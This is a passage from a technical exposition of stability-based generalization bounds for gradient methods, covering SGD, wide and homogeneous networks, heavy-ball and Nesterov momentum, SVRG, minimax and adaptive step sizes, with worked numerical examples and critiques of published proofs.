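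Let $d_t=w_t-w'_t$. Smoothness bounds the squared gradient difference by $\beta^2\delta_t^2$ at an ordinary step, and at a hit it is at most $4G^2$. Averaged over the index, the cross term becomes

$$-2\eta_t\langle\nabla F_S(w_t)-\nabla F_{S'}(w'_t),\,d_t\rangle.$$

Split this as in the nonsmooth proof, by adding and subtracting $\nabla F_S(w'_t)$. We can drop one part because $F_S$ is convex, and in the other the gradients differ by at most $2G/n$. Hence

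$$\mathbb E_{i_t}\delta_{t+1}^2\le(1+\beta^2\eta_t^2)\,\delta_t^2+\frac{4G\eta_t}n\delta_t+\frac{4G^2\eta_t^2}n.$$

The growth now depends on the square of the step size. This growth can occur. For example, if half the examples have the loss $\beta w^2/2$ and half have $-\beta w^2/2$, the average loss is flat, and an ordinary step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\beta)^2$ or $(1+\eta\beta)^2$ with equal probability. The mean of these factors is exactly $1+\beta^2\eta^2$.

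With $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=10$, the distance can now grow by a factor of about 145 in 1,000 steps instead of $e^{95}$. That is still large, but steps of order $1/\sqrt T$ keep the growth bounded for any $T$. With $\eta=0.1/\sqrt T$ and the other numbers as before, the squared distance grows by a factor of at most $e$ over the whole run. Solving the recursion by the comparison argument bounds the root-mean-square drift by 0.011, and the parameters can move up to 22. With steps of $0.1/t$, the stability bound was 0.02 and the parameters could move only up to 1.2.

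This is enough for the usual convex rate. Lei and Ying's Theorem 9 gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ after about $n$ steps of order $1/\sqrt T$. The training loss may even curve slightly downwards. By their Remark 8, it is enough that, for some constant $K$,

$$\mathbb E\langle\nabla F_S(w_t)-\nabla F_S(w'_t),\,d_t\rangle\ge-K\eta_t\,\mathbb E\,\delta_t^2,$$

which changes the growth factor to $1+(\beta^2+2K)\eta_t^2$.

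In Lei and Ying's ranking example, the natural squared loss compares pairs of examples and is convex. Rewriting it so that each update uses only one example introduces a subtracted square, which makes the single-example losses nonconvex.

In Theorem 8, Lei and Ying assume that $F_S$ is convex for every dataset $S$. Read literally, this makes every individual loss convex, because a dataset could consist of $n$ copies of one example, and then $F_S$ is that example's loss. But the proof only needs $F_S$ to be convex for one of the two neighbouring datasets. To bound the expected gap, we can therefore apply the argument whenever the random dataset has a convex training loss and use the range of the loss otherwise. If convexity fails with probability 0.001 and the loss lies in $[0,1]$, this adds at most 0.001 to the bound.

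The argument also needs sampling with replacement, because with shuffled data the averaged gradient is not the gradient of $F_S$.

If $F_S$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex, the averaged cross term shrinks the squared distance by $2\eta\lambda\delta_t^2$, which outweighs the growth once $\eta$ is below $2\lambda/\beta^2$. For steps $\eta_t=2/(\lambda(t+s))$, with a large enough constant $s$, Lei and Ying's Theorem 10 gives

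$$\big(\mathbb E\,\delta_t^2\big)^{1/2}\lesssim\frac{4G}\lambda\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{n(t+s)}}+\frac1n\Big).$$

After about $n$ steps, this bound has the same order, $G/(\lambda n)$, as when every loss is strongly convex, but the steps have to be much smaller. With $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the step-size limit $2\lambda/\beta^2$ is 0.002, compared with about 0.2 in the strongly convex case.

Strong convexity is necessary only in the directions in which the runs can differ. In least squares, the loss on one example curves only along its input $x$, so it is not strongly convex in two or more dimensions. But SGD started from zero stays in the span of the inputs, where the average loss has positive curvature in every direction. The inputs in $S$ and $S'$ may span different spaces, so Lei and Ying compare both runs with a third, in which a zero example replaces the changed one, and add the two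 distances.

### Wide networks have little negative curvature

Smoothness bounds the second derivatives of the loss above and below, but only negative curvature separates the runs when steps are small. Suppose that all second derivatives along the segment between the runs lie between $-\kappa$ and $\beta$, and that $\eta\le2/\beta$. Averaging the matrix of second derivatives along the segment, as in the convex case, shows that a step stretches the distance by a factor of at most $1+\eta\kappa$. Over $T$ steps, the distance then stretches by a factor of at most $e$ if $\kappa\le1/(\eta T)$. For $\eta=0.01$ and $T=50{,}000$, this condition is $\kappa\le0.002$.

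*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* proves such a bound for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units and the squared loss. The network's output is a sum over the units, scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, with a smooth activation function. The second derivative of the squared loss has two parts. One is the outer product of the network's gradient with itself, which is never negative. The other is the prediction error times the curvature of the network, and this curvature is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, because each unit has its own weights. The prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the starting point, so

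$$\kappa\le\frac b{\sqrt m}\max\{1,\|w-w_0\|\}$$

for a constant $b$.

We still have to bound how far SGD travels. Expanding $\|w_{t+1}-w_0\|^2$ and using the self-bounding property, as in the proof of the fast rate for convex losses, gives $\|w_t-w_0\|\le2\sqrt{\eta TC_0}$, where $C_0$ bounds the initial loss on each example. This distance bound requires small curvature, and the curvature bound requires a small distance, so we prove them together by induction over the steps. The distance bound up to step $t$ controls the curvature there, which gives the distance bound at step $t+1$.

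A wide enough network then has the on-average bound

$$\Delta_2^2\le\frac{8e^2\beta\eta^2}n\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E F_S(w_t).$$

This is the bound for smooth convex losses, with $e^2$ in place of $e$. It permits constant steps and any number of passes, provided the width grows with them.

The required width is the weakness. The distance bound alone assumes

$$m\ge64\,C_0b^2(\eta T)^3.$$

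With $b=C_0=1$ and $\eta T=500$, as in the running example, that is eight billion hidden units.

The stability proof for full-batch descent requires less width. The training loss never rises in this setting, so the prediction error stays bounded on one of the two runs, and the curvature bound depends on the distance between the runs instead of their distance from initialization. As long as the distance between the runs is small, a width of order $(\eta T)^2$ is enough. The same kind of induction works, but it now bounds the distance between the runs.

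Bounding the excess risk of full-batch descent again requires a width of order $(\eta T)^3$. If a minimizer of the expected loss lies at a bounded distance from the start, choosing $\eta T$ of order $\sqrt n$ gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. If that minimizer has zero loss, choosing $\eta T$ of order $n$ gives an excess risk of order $1/n$. For $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, these two choices require widths of about a million and a trillion, respectively. In their paper on momentum, Lei and colleagues list neural networks among the nonconvex models for which stability now gives optimal rates. For shallow networks, at least, the theorems apply when the network is so wide that it is almost linear in its parameters near the starting point.

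### Following only the direction of the weights

Ma and colleagues use a different property of networks, homogeneity. A function of the weights is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all weights by any $r>0$ multiplies its value by $r^H$. For example, a three-layer network with ReLU activations, $\max(0,x)$, and no bias terms has $H=3$, so doubling the weights multiplies the output by 8. Layers that divide their weights by their norm add nothing to $H$, so a deep network whose last three layers are unnormalized can also have $H=3$.

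A classifier that uses only the sign of the output depends only on the direction $v=w/\|w\|$. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the drift and the generalization gap on the unit sphere. They use the loss $\max(0,-y\Phi(w;x))$, where $\Phi$ is the network's output, because this loss is also $H$-homogeneous. Its gradient scales as $\|w\|^{H-1}$, so dividing the SGD update by $\|w_t\|$ gives

$$\frac{w_{t+1}}{\|w_t\|}=v_t-\tilde\eta_t\nabla f(v_t;z_{i_t}),\qquad\tilde\eta_t=\eta_t\|w_t\|^{H-2}.$$

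The direction moves with the effective step size $\tilde\eta_t$. If the weights shrink during training and $H>2$, this can be much smaller than $\eta_t$.

The weights do shrink under this loss. For a homogeneous function $\langle w,\nabla f(w)\rangle=Hf(w)$, and expanding the square gives

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=\|w_t\|^2\big(1-2H\tilde\eta_tf(v_t;z_{i_t})+\tilde\eta_t^2\|\nabla f(v_t;z_{i_t})\|^2\big).$$

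Let $\ell^*$ be the lowest expected loss over all directions. Label noise keeps it above zero. Ma and colleagues assume that the training loss at $v_t$ never falls below $\ell^*/2$. If the effective steps $\tilde\eta_t$ are of order $1/t$ with a suitable constant, the expected squared norm of $w_t$ then falls at least as fast as $1/t$. The actual steps are $\tilde\eta_t/\|w_t\|^{H-2}$, so by Jensen's inequality their mean is at least of order $t^{(H-4)/2}$, which is $1/\sqrt t$ for $H=3$.

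The drift $\delta_t$ between the two directions grows in two ways. An ordinary gradient step stretches it by at most $1+\beta\tilde\eta_t$, and returning to the sphere stretches it again, by at most the larger of the two runs' ratios $\|w_t\|/\|w_{t+1}\|$. Both factors are $1$ plus a term of order $1/t$. Let $M$ be the largest loss on the sphere, and let $\tilde\eta_t=2a/(H\ell^*(t+2))$ with $a\ge1$. Then, after a fixed number of initial steps,

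$$\mathbb E\,\delta_{t+1}\le e^{k/t}\,\mathbb E\,\delta_t+\frac{8a(G+\gamma n)}{H\ell^*nt},\qquad k=\frac{4a}{\ell^*}\Big(M+\frac\beta H\Big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ bounds the difference between the loss gradient and the gradient of some $\beta$-smooth function, which allows for kinks such as those of ReLU. The first-hit argument then applies with $k$ in place of $\beta c$, and for fixed constants and $\gamma=0$ the gap is of order $T^{k/(k+1)}/n$.

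The first term in Ma and colleagues' bound should be $Mt_0/n$, not $t_0/n$, because the loss can change by $M$ after an early hit. Their theorem is correct as stated when $M\le1$, and for larger $M$ only the constant changes.

The exponent is a more serious limitation. Since $M\ge\ell^*$, $k$ is always above 4, so the bound stays small only while $T$ is below order $n^{1+1/k}$, which is less than $n^{1.25}$. In Ma and colleagues' example, the loss is $(w_1^2+2w_2^2)^{3/2}$ and $k$ is about 34 for $a=1$. For $n=10{,}000$ and ignoring constants, that allows about 13,000 steps, or 1.3 passes. Kinks tighten the limit further, because if $\gamma$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, the bound is of order $(T/n)^{k/(k+1)}$ and vanishes only for less than one pass.

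The lower limit on the training loss also excludes networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. Ma and colleagues show that some condition like this is necessary, because the gap is at least $\ell^*/2$ if the training loss falls below $\ell^*/2$.

The step size also can't be fixed in advance. The proof sets $\tilde\eta_t$, so the actual step depends on the current norm of the weights and differs between the paired runs. Ma and colleagues still implemented this rule for a three-layer ReLU network. Steps proportional to $1/(t\|w_t\|)$ gave about the same training accuracy as steps of order $1/\sqrt t$, and both did better than $1/t$.

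The direction still changes in steps of order $1/t$, so it can travel a total distance of at most order $\ln T$. This limit is less restrictive on a unit sphere than in the full parameter space, because no two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart.

Ma and colleagues also remove the gradient bound $G$. They combine the first-hit argument with on-average model stability by averaging the squared drift only over runs in which the replaced example is not sampled in the first $t_0$ steps. They then use the self-bounding property to replace $G$ with the loss, which is at most $M$ on the sphere. This version requires a smooth loss ($\gamma=0$). In the illustration above, it allows about 15,000 steps instead of 13,000.

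## Momentum, variance reduction and two-player training

In the proofs so far, the next parameters depend only on the current parameters and the example in use. Many training methods carry something more from step to step. Heavy-ball momentum, which Polyak introduced in 1964, keeps a sum of past gradients with geometrically decaying weights:

$$m_t=\mu m_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta m_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at $w_t$, the memory $m$ starts at zero, and $\mu$ is often 0.9. Paired runs can now have identical parameters and still separate at the next step because their memories differ. The proof therefore has to track both parameters and memory, and the map that updates them together need not be nonexpansive.

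### A smooth convex step that stretches distances

Take the one-dimensional loss $hw^2/2$ and let $d_t=w_t-w'_t$. At an ordinary step,

$$\begin{pmatrix}d_{t+1}\\d_t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1+\mu-\eta h&-\mu\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d_t\\d_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\mu=0.9$ and $\eta h=0.1$ the top row is $(1.8,\,-0.9)$. If the runs agree until a hit moves them 1 apart, and no further hits follow, the distance goes 1, 1.8, 2.34, 2.59, 2.56, 2.27 and eventually decays to zero, because both eigenvalues of the matrix have absolute value $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$. But the matrix stretches some states by a factor of 2.21. A proof that multiplies by this factor at every step gives a bound of nearly 2,800 after ten steps, while the true distance never reaches 2.6.

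If the loss has no curvature, the effect of a hit is permanent. The hit changes the memory by up to $2G$, and this difference enters the following updates with weights $1,\mu,\mu^2,\dots$, so the runs end at most $2G\eta/(1-\mu)$ apart. A hit has the same effect on plain SGD with the effective step size $\eta/(1-\mu)$, which is $10\eta$ for $\mu=0.9$.

For full-batch training on quadratic losses, we can solve the recursion exactly. The matrix of second derivatives is then the same at every step, so we can treat each of its eigenvalues $h$ separately. Each step adds an error of at most $2G\eta/n$, and $j$ steps later this error has been multiplied by

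$$u_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j}r_1^{\,j-i}r_2^{\,i},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the eigenvalues of the $2\times2$ matrix. Their product is $\mu$, and for $\eta\beta\le2(1+\mu)$ neither exceeds 1 in absolute value. The smaller one is at most $\sqrt\mu$, so $|u_j|\le1/(1-\sqrt\mu)$ and

$$\delta_T\le\frac{2G\eta T}{(1-\sqrt\mu)\,n}.$$

Chen and colleagues proved a bound of this form, with 4 in place of 2. Lei and colleagues restate it with the smoothness constant under the root, where the momentum coefficient should be. A slightly tighter bound is possible. Up to scaling, $u_j$ is a Chebyshev polynomial, and $|u_j|$ is largest at $h=0$, where it is below $1/(1-\mu)$. For quadratic losses, full-batch heavy-ball therefore satisfies the same worst-case drift bound as plain gradient descent at the effective step size.

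### Nesterov's method and a conjecture

Nesterov's accelerated method evaluates the gradient at a look-ahead point:

$$y_t=w_t+\mu_t(w_t-w_{t-1}),\qquad w_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\nabla F_S(y_t),\qquad\mu_t=\frac{t-1}{t+2}.$$

For smooth convex losses, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method has optimization error of order $D^2/(\eta T^2)$, compared with $D^2/(\eta T)$ for gradient descent. Chen and colleagues showed that its uniform stability on quadratic losses is at most $4\eta G^2T^2/n$.

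A linear loss shows where $T^2$ comes from. The product $\mu_{k+1}\mu_{k+2}\cdots\mu_j$ telescopes to $\frac{k(k+1)(k+2)}{j(j+1)(j+2)}$, and summing this over all later steps $j$ gives $k/2$, so an error made at step $k$ grows by a factor of up to $1+k/2$. This factor increases with $k$ because the momentum coefficient is closer to 1 later in training. Adding up the errors from all steps gives a drift of about $G\eta T^2/(4n)$.

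Since $\eta T^2$ replaces $\eta T$ in both the stability term and the optimization term, the best achievable sum is still of order $GD/\sqrt n$, and Nesterov's method reaches it in far fewer steps. With $n=10{,}000$, $D=G=\beta=1$ and $\eta=1$, gradient descent needs about 100 full-batch steps and Nesterov's method about 10, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the $T^2/n$ rate holds for all smooth convex losses.

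### How curvature that changes can drive the runs apart

Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, disproved the conjecture. In one dimension the difference between the runs satisfies

$$d_{t+1}=(1-\eta h_t)\big[(1+\mu_t)d_t-\mu_td_{t-1}\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the average curvature between the two look-ahead points. For a quadratic loss $h_t$ is constant. For a general convex loss it can be anything between 0 and $\beta$, and it can change at every step.

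With $\eta=1/\beta$ and $\mu_t=0.9$, the difference between the runs can grow when the curvature repeats the pattern flat, flat, maximal. If the runs coincide now but were 1 apart at the previous step, the next two differences are $-0.9$ and $-1.71$. At the third step, the maximal curvature makes the runs coincide again, but the previous difference is now $-1.71$ instead of 1. Each three-step cycle therefore multiplies the difference by $-1.71$, so its size grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step on average. Neither curvature causes this growth alone, because constant maximal curvature makes the runs coincide after one step and zero curvature keeps the distance bounded.

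Attia and Koren construct a convex function on which Nesterov's method meets such a pattern by running the algorithm and adding curvature as it proceeds. They begin with the linear function $-Gx$ and follow two runs, one from 0 and one from a small $\epsilon$. At the 30th step (for $\eta=1/\beta$), they give the function curvature $\beta$ exactly on the interval between the two runs' look-ahead points. Both runs move steadily to the right, so the change does not affect any earlier step. At that step the run behind is on the steeper part and gains speed. It then overtakes the other run and pulls away along the stretch of constant slope that follows. Ten steps later they insert another curved interval, and so on. The distance between the runs at least triples from one interval to the next.

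The growth stops because every curved interval makes the slope less steep, and the construction can use up only about half of the initial slope $G$. When it stops, the runs are at least $G/(3\beta)$ apart. The function ends in a plateau, so it has a minimum.

To apply this to datasets, they give nearly all examples this loss. The one changed example has zero loss in $S$. In $S'$ its loss has a slope at the starting point that disappears after the first step, so it pushes the run on $S'$ ahead by about $\beta\eta^2G/n$ and has no effect afterwards. The uniform stability of full-batch training is therefore at least of order $e^{c\eta\beta T}/n$, for a constant $c$, at regularly spaced values of $T$ until this lower bound reaches $G^2/(3\beta)$.

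With the constants in the proof and $\eta=1/\beta$, that takes at most 140 steps for 10,000 examples. The result is not striking at that size, because a linear loss produces a drift of about $0.5\,G/\beta$ in 140 steps. For a million examples, the construction needs at most 190 steps to change a test loss by $0.33\,G^2/\beta$, more than the $0.14\,G^2/\beta$ that the bound for quadratics would allow. The function is tailored to one step size and one pair of datasets, so the result does not show that Nesterov's method has a large generalization gap on typical data. Attia and Koren leave open whether some other method with the $1/T^2$ convergence rate has polynomial stability.

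### Why random sampling gives polynomial bounds

Lei and colleagues (2026) prove that on-average model stability grows only polynomially for a stochastic version of Nesterov's method, for any momentum coefficients between 0 and 1. They explain that this does not contradict Attia and Koren's earlier result, because that result is about full-batch training and about uniform rather than on-average stability.

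Only the first reason is needed. Their proof bounds the drift by the distance that the runs travel. If neither run has used the changed example, the drift is zero. Otherwise it is at most the sum of the two distances from the starting point. Unrolling the updates shows that a gradient counts at most $T+1$ times in the final position, so with gradients bounded by $G$ each run travels at most $\eta GT(T+3)/2$. A hit occurs within $T$ steps with probability at most $T/n$, and hence

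$$\mathbb E\,\delta_T\le\frac{\eta G\,T^2(T+3)}n.$$

This holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, without assuming convexity or smoothness. The bound is polynomial even in the worst case, so the results are compatible for some reason other than averaging over datasets. In full-batch training every step uses the changed example, so the factor $T/n$ disappears and the argument gives a bound that does not depend on $n$. Attia and Koren's drift is compatible with that bound because it stops growing at a constant. Neither paper settles whether full-batch Nesterov training is stable on average.

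Lei and colleagues use convexity and the self-bounding property to replace $G$ by the training loss, which gives a bound on the mean squared drift of order $\eta\min(T,n)\,T^2/n$ times the sum of the training losses. These bounds are too loose for practical use. With $\eta=0.01$, $G=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound above exceeds 1 after 100 steps, which is one percent of a pass through the data. From $T=n$ onwards, the factor $\min(T,n)/n$ equals 1, so the bound from Lei and colleagues no longer improves with more data.

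### The proof for constant momentum

For a fixed $\mu<1$ Lei and colleagues prove a much better bound. The heavy-ball version shows how. Let $q_t$ be the difference between the two runs' gradients and $p_t$ the difference between their memories, and expand the square:

$$\delta_{t+1}^2=\delta_t^2-2\eta\langle d_t,p_t\rangle+\eta^2\|p_t\|^2,\qquad p_t=\sum_{k\le t}\mu^{t-k}q_k.$$

Co-coercivity gives a lower bound on $\langle d_k,q_k\rangle$, where both differences come from the same step. But $\langle d_t,p_t\rangle$ pairs today's distance with old gradients. To match the times, substitute $d_t=d_{t-1}-\eta p_{t-1}$ and repeat:

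$$\langle d_t,p_t\rangle=\sum_{k\le t}\mu^{t-k}\langle d_k,q_k\rangle-\eta\sum_{k<t}\mu^{t-k}\|p_k\|^2.$$

The price is the second sum, which together with $\eta^2\|p_t\|^2$ has to be bounded by gradient differences. Weighted Cauchy-Schwarz does this. For any $\rho$ between $\mu^2$ and 1,

$$\|p_t\|^2\le\frac{\rho}{\rho-\mu^2}\sum_{k\le t}\rho^{t-k}\|q_k\|^2.$$

Setting $\rho=\mu$ gives the smaller prefactor, $1/(1-\mu)$, but inserting the resulting bound into the sum over $\|p_k\|^2$ produces weights of $(t-k)\mu^{t-k}$, which are eventually too large to cancel against $\mu^{t-k}$. With $\rho=\mu(1+\mu)/2$, the prefactor is $(1+\mu)/(1-\mu)$ and the weights in the double sum stay within a constant times $\mu^{t-k}$. Lei and colleagues reach the same inequality by applying Young's inequality at every step.

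Collecting terms, each old $\|q_k\|^2$ has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{2\eta^2(1+\mu)(3-\mu)}{(1-\mu)^2}\,\mu^{t-k}.$$

If step $k$ was not a hit, co-coercivity subtracts $\frac{2\eta}\beta\mu^{t-k}\|q_k\|^2$. The subtraction is large enough when

$$\eta\le\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{\beta(1+\mu)(3-\mu)}.$$

At $\mu=0.9$ this step-size limit is about $0.0025/\beta$, or 0.01 for the logistic loss with inputs of length at most 1. For the Nesterov variant with constant momentum, it is about $0.0018/\beta$. These limits come from the method of proof, and the exact calculation for full-batch heavy-ball on quadratic losses allowed steps up to $3.8/\beta$. Because the limit depends on $(1-\mu)^2$, the growing momentum coefficients of Nesterov's original method needed a separate argument. In that method $1-\mu_t$ is about $3/t$, so the allowed step would be of order $1/(\beta T^2)$.

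Hits need the same treatment as for plain SGD, with a weighted inequality and the self-bounding property. Since earlier drifts now appear on the right-hand side, the proof replaces each mean squared drift by the largest one so far. The result is

$$\Delta_2^2\le\bigg(\frac{2(1+\mu)^2}{(1-\mu)^3}+\frac{T}{(1-\mu)^2n}\bigg)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}n\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E F_S(w_t).$$

### Most of the apparent cost is a larger step

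Lei and colleagues conclude that momentum worsens stability by at most a factor of order $(1-\mu)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 at $\mu=0.9$. That compares heavy-ball and plain SGD at the same $\eta$, although heavy-ball then moves ten times as far for the same gradients. Write $\bar\eta=\eta/(1-\mu)$ for the effective step size. The bound becomes

$$\Delta_2^2\le\bigg(\frac{2(1+\mu)^2}{1-\mu}+\frac Tn\bigg)\frac{8e\beta\bar\eta^2}n\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E F_S(w_t),$$

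and the second term in the brackets is now the same as for plain SGD. The table shows how much larger the drift bound is at $\mu=0.9$ than at $\mu=0$, for equal training losses.

| Passes over the data | Same $\eta$ | Same effective step size |
|---|---|---|
| Far less than one | 60 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 13 | 1.3 |

The first entry is 60 rather than 32 because the stated factor leaves out $1+\mu$. The remaining factor in the last column may well be an artefact of the proof. On a linear loss, drawing the changed example never separates the heavy-ball runs by more than it separates plain SGD runs at the effective step size, so the factor is at most 1 in that case.

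An auxiliary sequence makes the comparison natural. Lei and colleagues use it for the optimization error. The point

$$v_t=\frac{w_t-\mu w_{t-1}}{1-\mu}$$

follows the update $v_{t+1}=v_t-\bar\eta g_t$, which is plain SGD at the effective step size, except that the gradient still belongs to $w_t$. With suitable steps and at least about $n/(1-\mu)$ of them, they obtain an excess risk of order $\sqrt{F(w^*)/n}$, or $1/n$ if $F(w^*)<1/n$, as for plain SGD. So momentum keeps the optimal rate, but the theorem shows no gain from it, and at $\mu=0.9$ it asks for ten times as many steps as the corresponding result for SGD.

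Earlier results on heavy-ball with general losses were much more restrictive. Lei and colleagues describe a uniform stability bound by Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues for strongly convex losses, which requires the momentum coefficient $\mu$ to satisfy $\mu<\eta\beta\lambda/(3(\beta+\lambda))$. With $\eta=\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, $\mu$ must be below 0.00004.

### Designing a distance that shrinks

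Instead of unrolling the memory, one can measure the distance between joint states in a way that suits the algorithm. A Lyapunov function is a nonnegative function of the state that does not increase from step to step. For the $2\times2$ example above, with $\mu=0.9$ and $\eta h=0.1$, take

$$V_t=d_t^2-1.8\,d_td_{t-1}+0.9\,d_{t-1}^2.$$

Substituting the update gives $V_{t+1}=0.9\,V_t$ exactly. As the distance rises from 1 to 1.8 and then 2.34, $V$ falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.81. Completing the square gives $d_t^2\le10V_t$, so the distance is at most $\sqrt{10}$ times $\sqrt{V_t}$, and a bound on $V$ also bounds the distance.

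Hits fit in easily, because $\sqrt V$ is a norm and obeys the triangle inequality. A hit that moves the parameters by at most $2G\eta$ gives $\sqrt{V_{t+1}}\le\sqrt{0.9}\,\sqrt{V_t}+2G\eta$. If hits have probability $1/n$ and all examples share this curvature, taking expectations and summing the geometric series gives

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_T\le\sqrt{10}\cdot\frac{2G\eta}{(1-\sqrt{0.9})\,n}.$$

Li and Daescu apply the idea to Nesterov's method with constant momentum on smooth, strongly convex losses. The momentum coefficient is $\theta=\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}$, where $\kappa=\beta/\lambda$, and the step size is $1/\beta$. Their stability bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, whereas Chen and colleagues had $1/n$ for quadratics. Part of the gap arises because Li and Daescu average $V$ before taking the square root, which bounds the root-mean-square drift. Averaging $\sqrt V$ instead, as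 above, would restore $1/n$.

The more serious problem is that their function does not always decrease. In their notation the state consists of $\Delta w$ and $\Delta v$, the differences at the look-ahead point and at the preceding gradient step, and the function is

$$\|\Delta w-(1+\theta)\Delta v\|^2+\epsilon\|\Delta v\|^2.$$

Consider a state in which the first square is zero. If the curvature is $\lambda$, the next value is at least $4(1-1/\sqrt\kappa)^2$ times the current one, whatever $\epsilon$ is. This factor reaches 1 at $\kappa=4$ and is 3.24 at $\kappa=100$. The proof of the contraction rate instead relies on approximate eigenvalues, which are 1 and $1-2/\sqrt\kappa$, and uses only the second. For curvature $\lambda$, the exact calculation gives a double eigenvalue of $1-1/\sqrt\kappa$, so the method does contract there, but in a different distance.

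Li and Daescu also propose finding the distance by computer. They write the algorithm as a linear system that receives gradients as input, and describe the gradients with two inequalities, one for smoothness and one for strong convexity. The search for a quadratic Lyapunov function then becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software solves, and any solution it finds is a proof.

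Attia and Koren's pattern shows that the program as stated has no solution for $\kappa\ge25$. The two inequalities allow the curvature to change freely between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and repeating the pattern $\lambda,\lambda,\beta$ multiplies the difference between the runs by $-\theta(1+\theta)(1-1/\kappa)^2$ every three steps. This factor is $-1.024$ at $\kappa=25$, and its magnitude increases with $\kappa$, so the difference grows and no distance can shrink along the sequence. Regularized problems in machine learning often have $\kappa$ in the hundreds or more. A certificate for them needs further information about the gradients, such as the fact that in full-batch training they are all gradients of one function.

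### Variance reduction

Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG) carries a reference point $\tilde w$ from step to step. It computes the full gradient at $\tilde w$ once and then takes $m$ cheap steps

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\big[\nabla f(w_k;z_{i_k})-\nabla f(\tilde w;z_{i_k})+\nabla F_S(\tilde w)\big],$$

after which it chooses a new reference point at random from these $m$ iterates. The added terms have mean zero and cancel much of the sampling noise once $w_k$ and $\tilde w$ are both near the minimizer.

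They also make the drift between the two runs depend on earlier iterates. For example, suppose that half the examples have loss $\beta w^2/2$ and half have zero loss, and that the two runs have the same current parameters but reference points 1 apart. After one ordinary step, the runs are $\eta\beta/2$ apart. The changed example also now affects every step, through the full gradient.

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Learning Theory of the SVRG*, split the update into an ordinary SGD step plus the zero-mean correction. In the expanded square, the inner product of the correction with the current distance averages to zero. What remains is the squared size of the correction's difference between the runs, whose mean is at most

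$$R=\frac1n\sum_j\|\nabla f(\tilde w;z_j)-\nabla f(\tilde w';z'_j)\|^2.$$

This quantity is fixed during the $m$ steps. They add it to the squared drift and follow

$$U=\delta^2+2m\eta^2R$$

from one reference point to the next. The choice works because the new reference point is a random iterate, so the expected new $R$ is the average of the same sum over the $m$ steps. At each of those steps, co-coercivity subtracts a multiple of the sum over the unchanged examples. For $\eta\le1/(2\beta)$ the subtraction covers their part of the new $2m\eta^2R$. The changed example's part has weight $1/n$, and the self-bounding property turns it into a training loss. With $N$ inner steps in total,

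$$\Delta_2^2\le\frac{16e\beta m\eta^2}nF(w_0)+\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}n\Big(4+\frac Nn\Big)\sum_{k<N}\mathbb E F_S(w_k).$$

Apart from the first term, this is close to the bound for SGD, which has $1+N/n$ in the brackets, but the first term can dominate. With $m=n=10{,}000$, five rounds, $\eta=0.01$, $\beta=1$, an initial loss of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.01, the bound on $\Delta_2$ is 0.056. Without the first term it would be 0.031.

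Earlier analyses that Lei and colleagues cite either treated SVRG as a black box or needed step sizes that shrink like $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. The new bound allows constant step sizes, with which SVRG can minimize the training loss without SGD's error floor. The excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so variance reduction improves the optimization without changing the statistical rate. The same proof method covers SAGA, which stores a past gradient for every example instead of using one reference point.

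### Two players

In minimax training, one player chooses $x$ to lower an objective $\varphi(x,y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to raise it. Simultaneous gradient steps move the pair $u=(x,y)$ by $-\eta\Psi(u)$, where $\Psi=(\nabla_x\varphi,-\nabla_y\varphi)$. If $\varphi$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, then $\Psi$ is monotone, but it need not be co-coercive. For $\varphi=\beta xy$, the vector $\Psi(u)-\Psi(v)$ is perpendicular to $u-v$, and a step multiplies the distance between any two points by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\beta^2}$, which gets smaller as $\eta$ shrinks but stays above 1 for every $\eta>0$.

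The squared-distance proof still works, because dropping the monotone part of the cross term leaves the same recursion as for losses that are convex only on average, with $G$ now bounding $\|\Psi\|$. The same comparison argument solves it. With $\beta=G=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $T=50{,}000$, a step size of 0.01 gives a drift bound of 1.8, and a step size of $1/\sqrt T\approx0.0045$ gives 0.11.

Changing the algorithm can remove the growth. The extragradient method takes a trial step, then updates the original point using the gradient at the trial point, which gives $u-\eta\Psi(u-\eta\Psi(u))$. On $\beta xy$, each update multiplies squared distances by $1-\eta^2\beta^2+\eta^4\beta^4$, which is below 1 for $\eta<1/\beta$.

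### Adaptive step sizes

Adam and related methods divide each coordinate of the update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Boudou and colleagues' theorem rules out a general monotonicity guarantee for such scaling. The running average causes a further problem, because sampling the changed example alters the size of later steps even on a linear loss.

Consider one coordinate, without momentum, where the update is

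$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta g_t}{\sqrt{s_t}},\qquad s_t=0.999\,s_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2.$$

Suppose every gradient is 0.01 in both runs, except that the first run has a gradient of 1 at one hit. Before the hit, $\sqrt{s_t}=0.01$ and both runs move by $\eta$ per step. The hit moves the first run by about $30\eta$ and raises its $\sqrt{s_t}$ to 0.033. Its next steps are therefore only $0.3\eta$ long, and the step length takes thousands of steps to recover. In total the first run falls about $1{,}500\eta$ behind. Two runs of plain SGD, with a step size chosen to move equally fast on ordinary examples, would separate by about $100\eta$.

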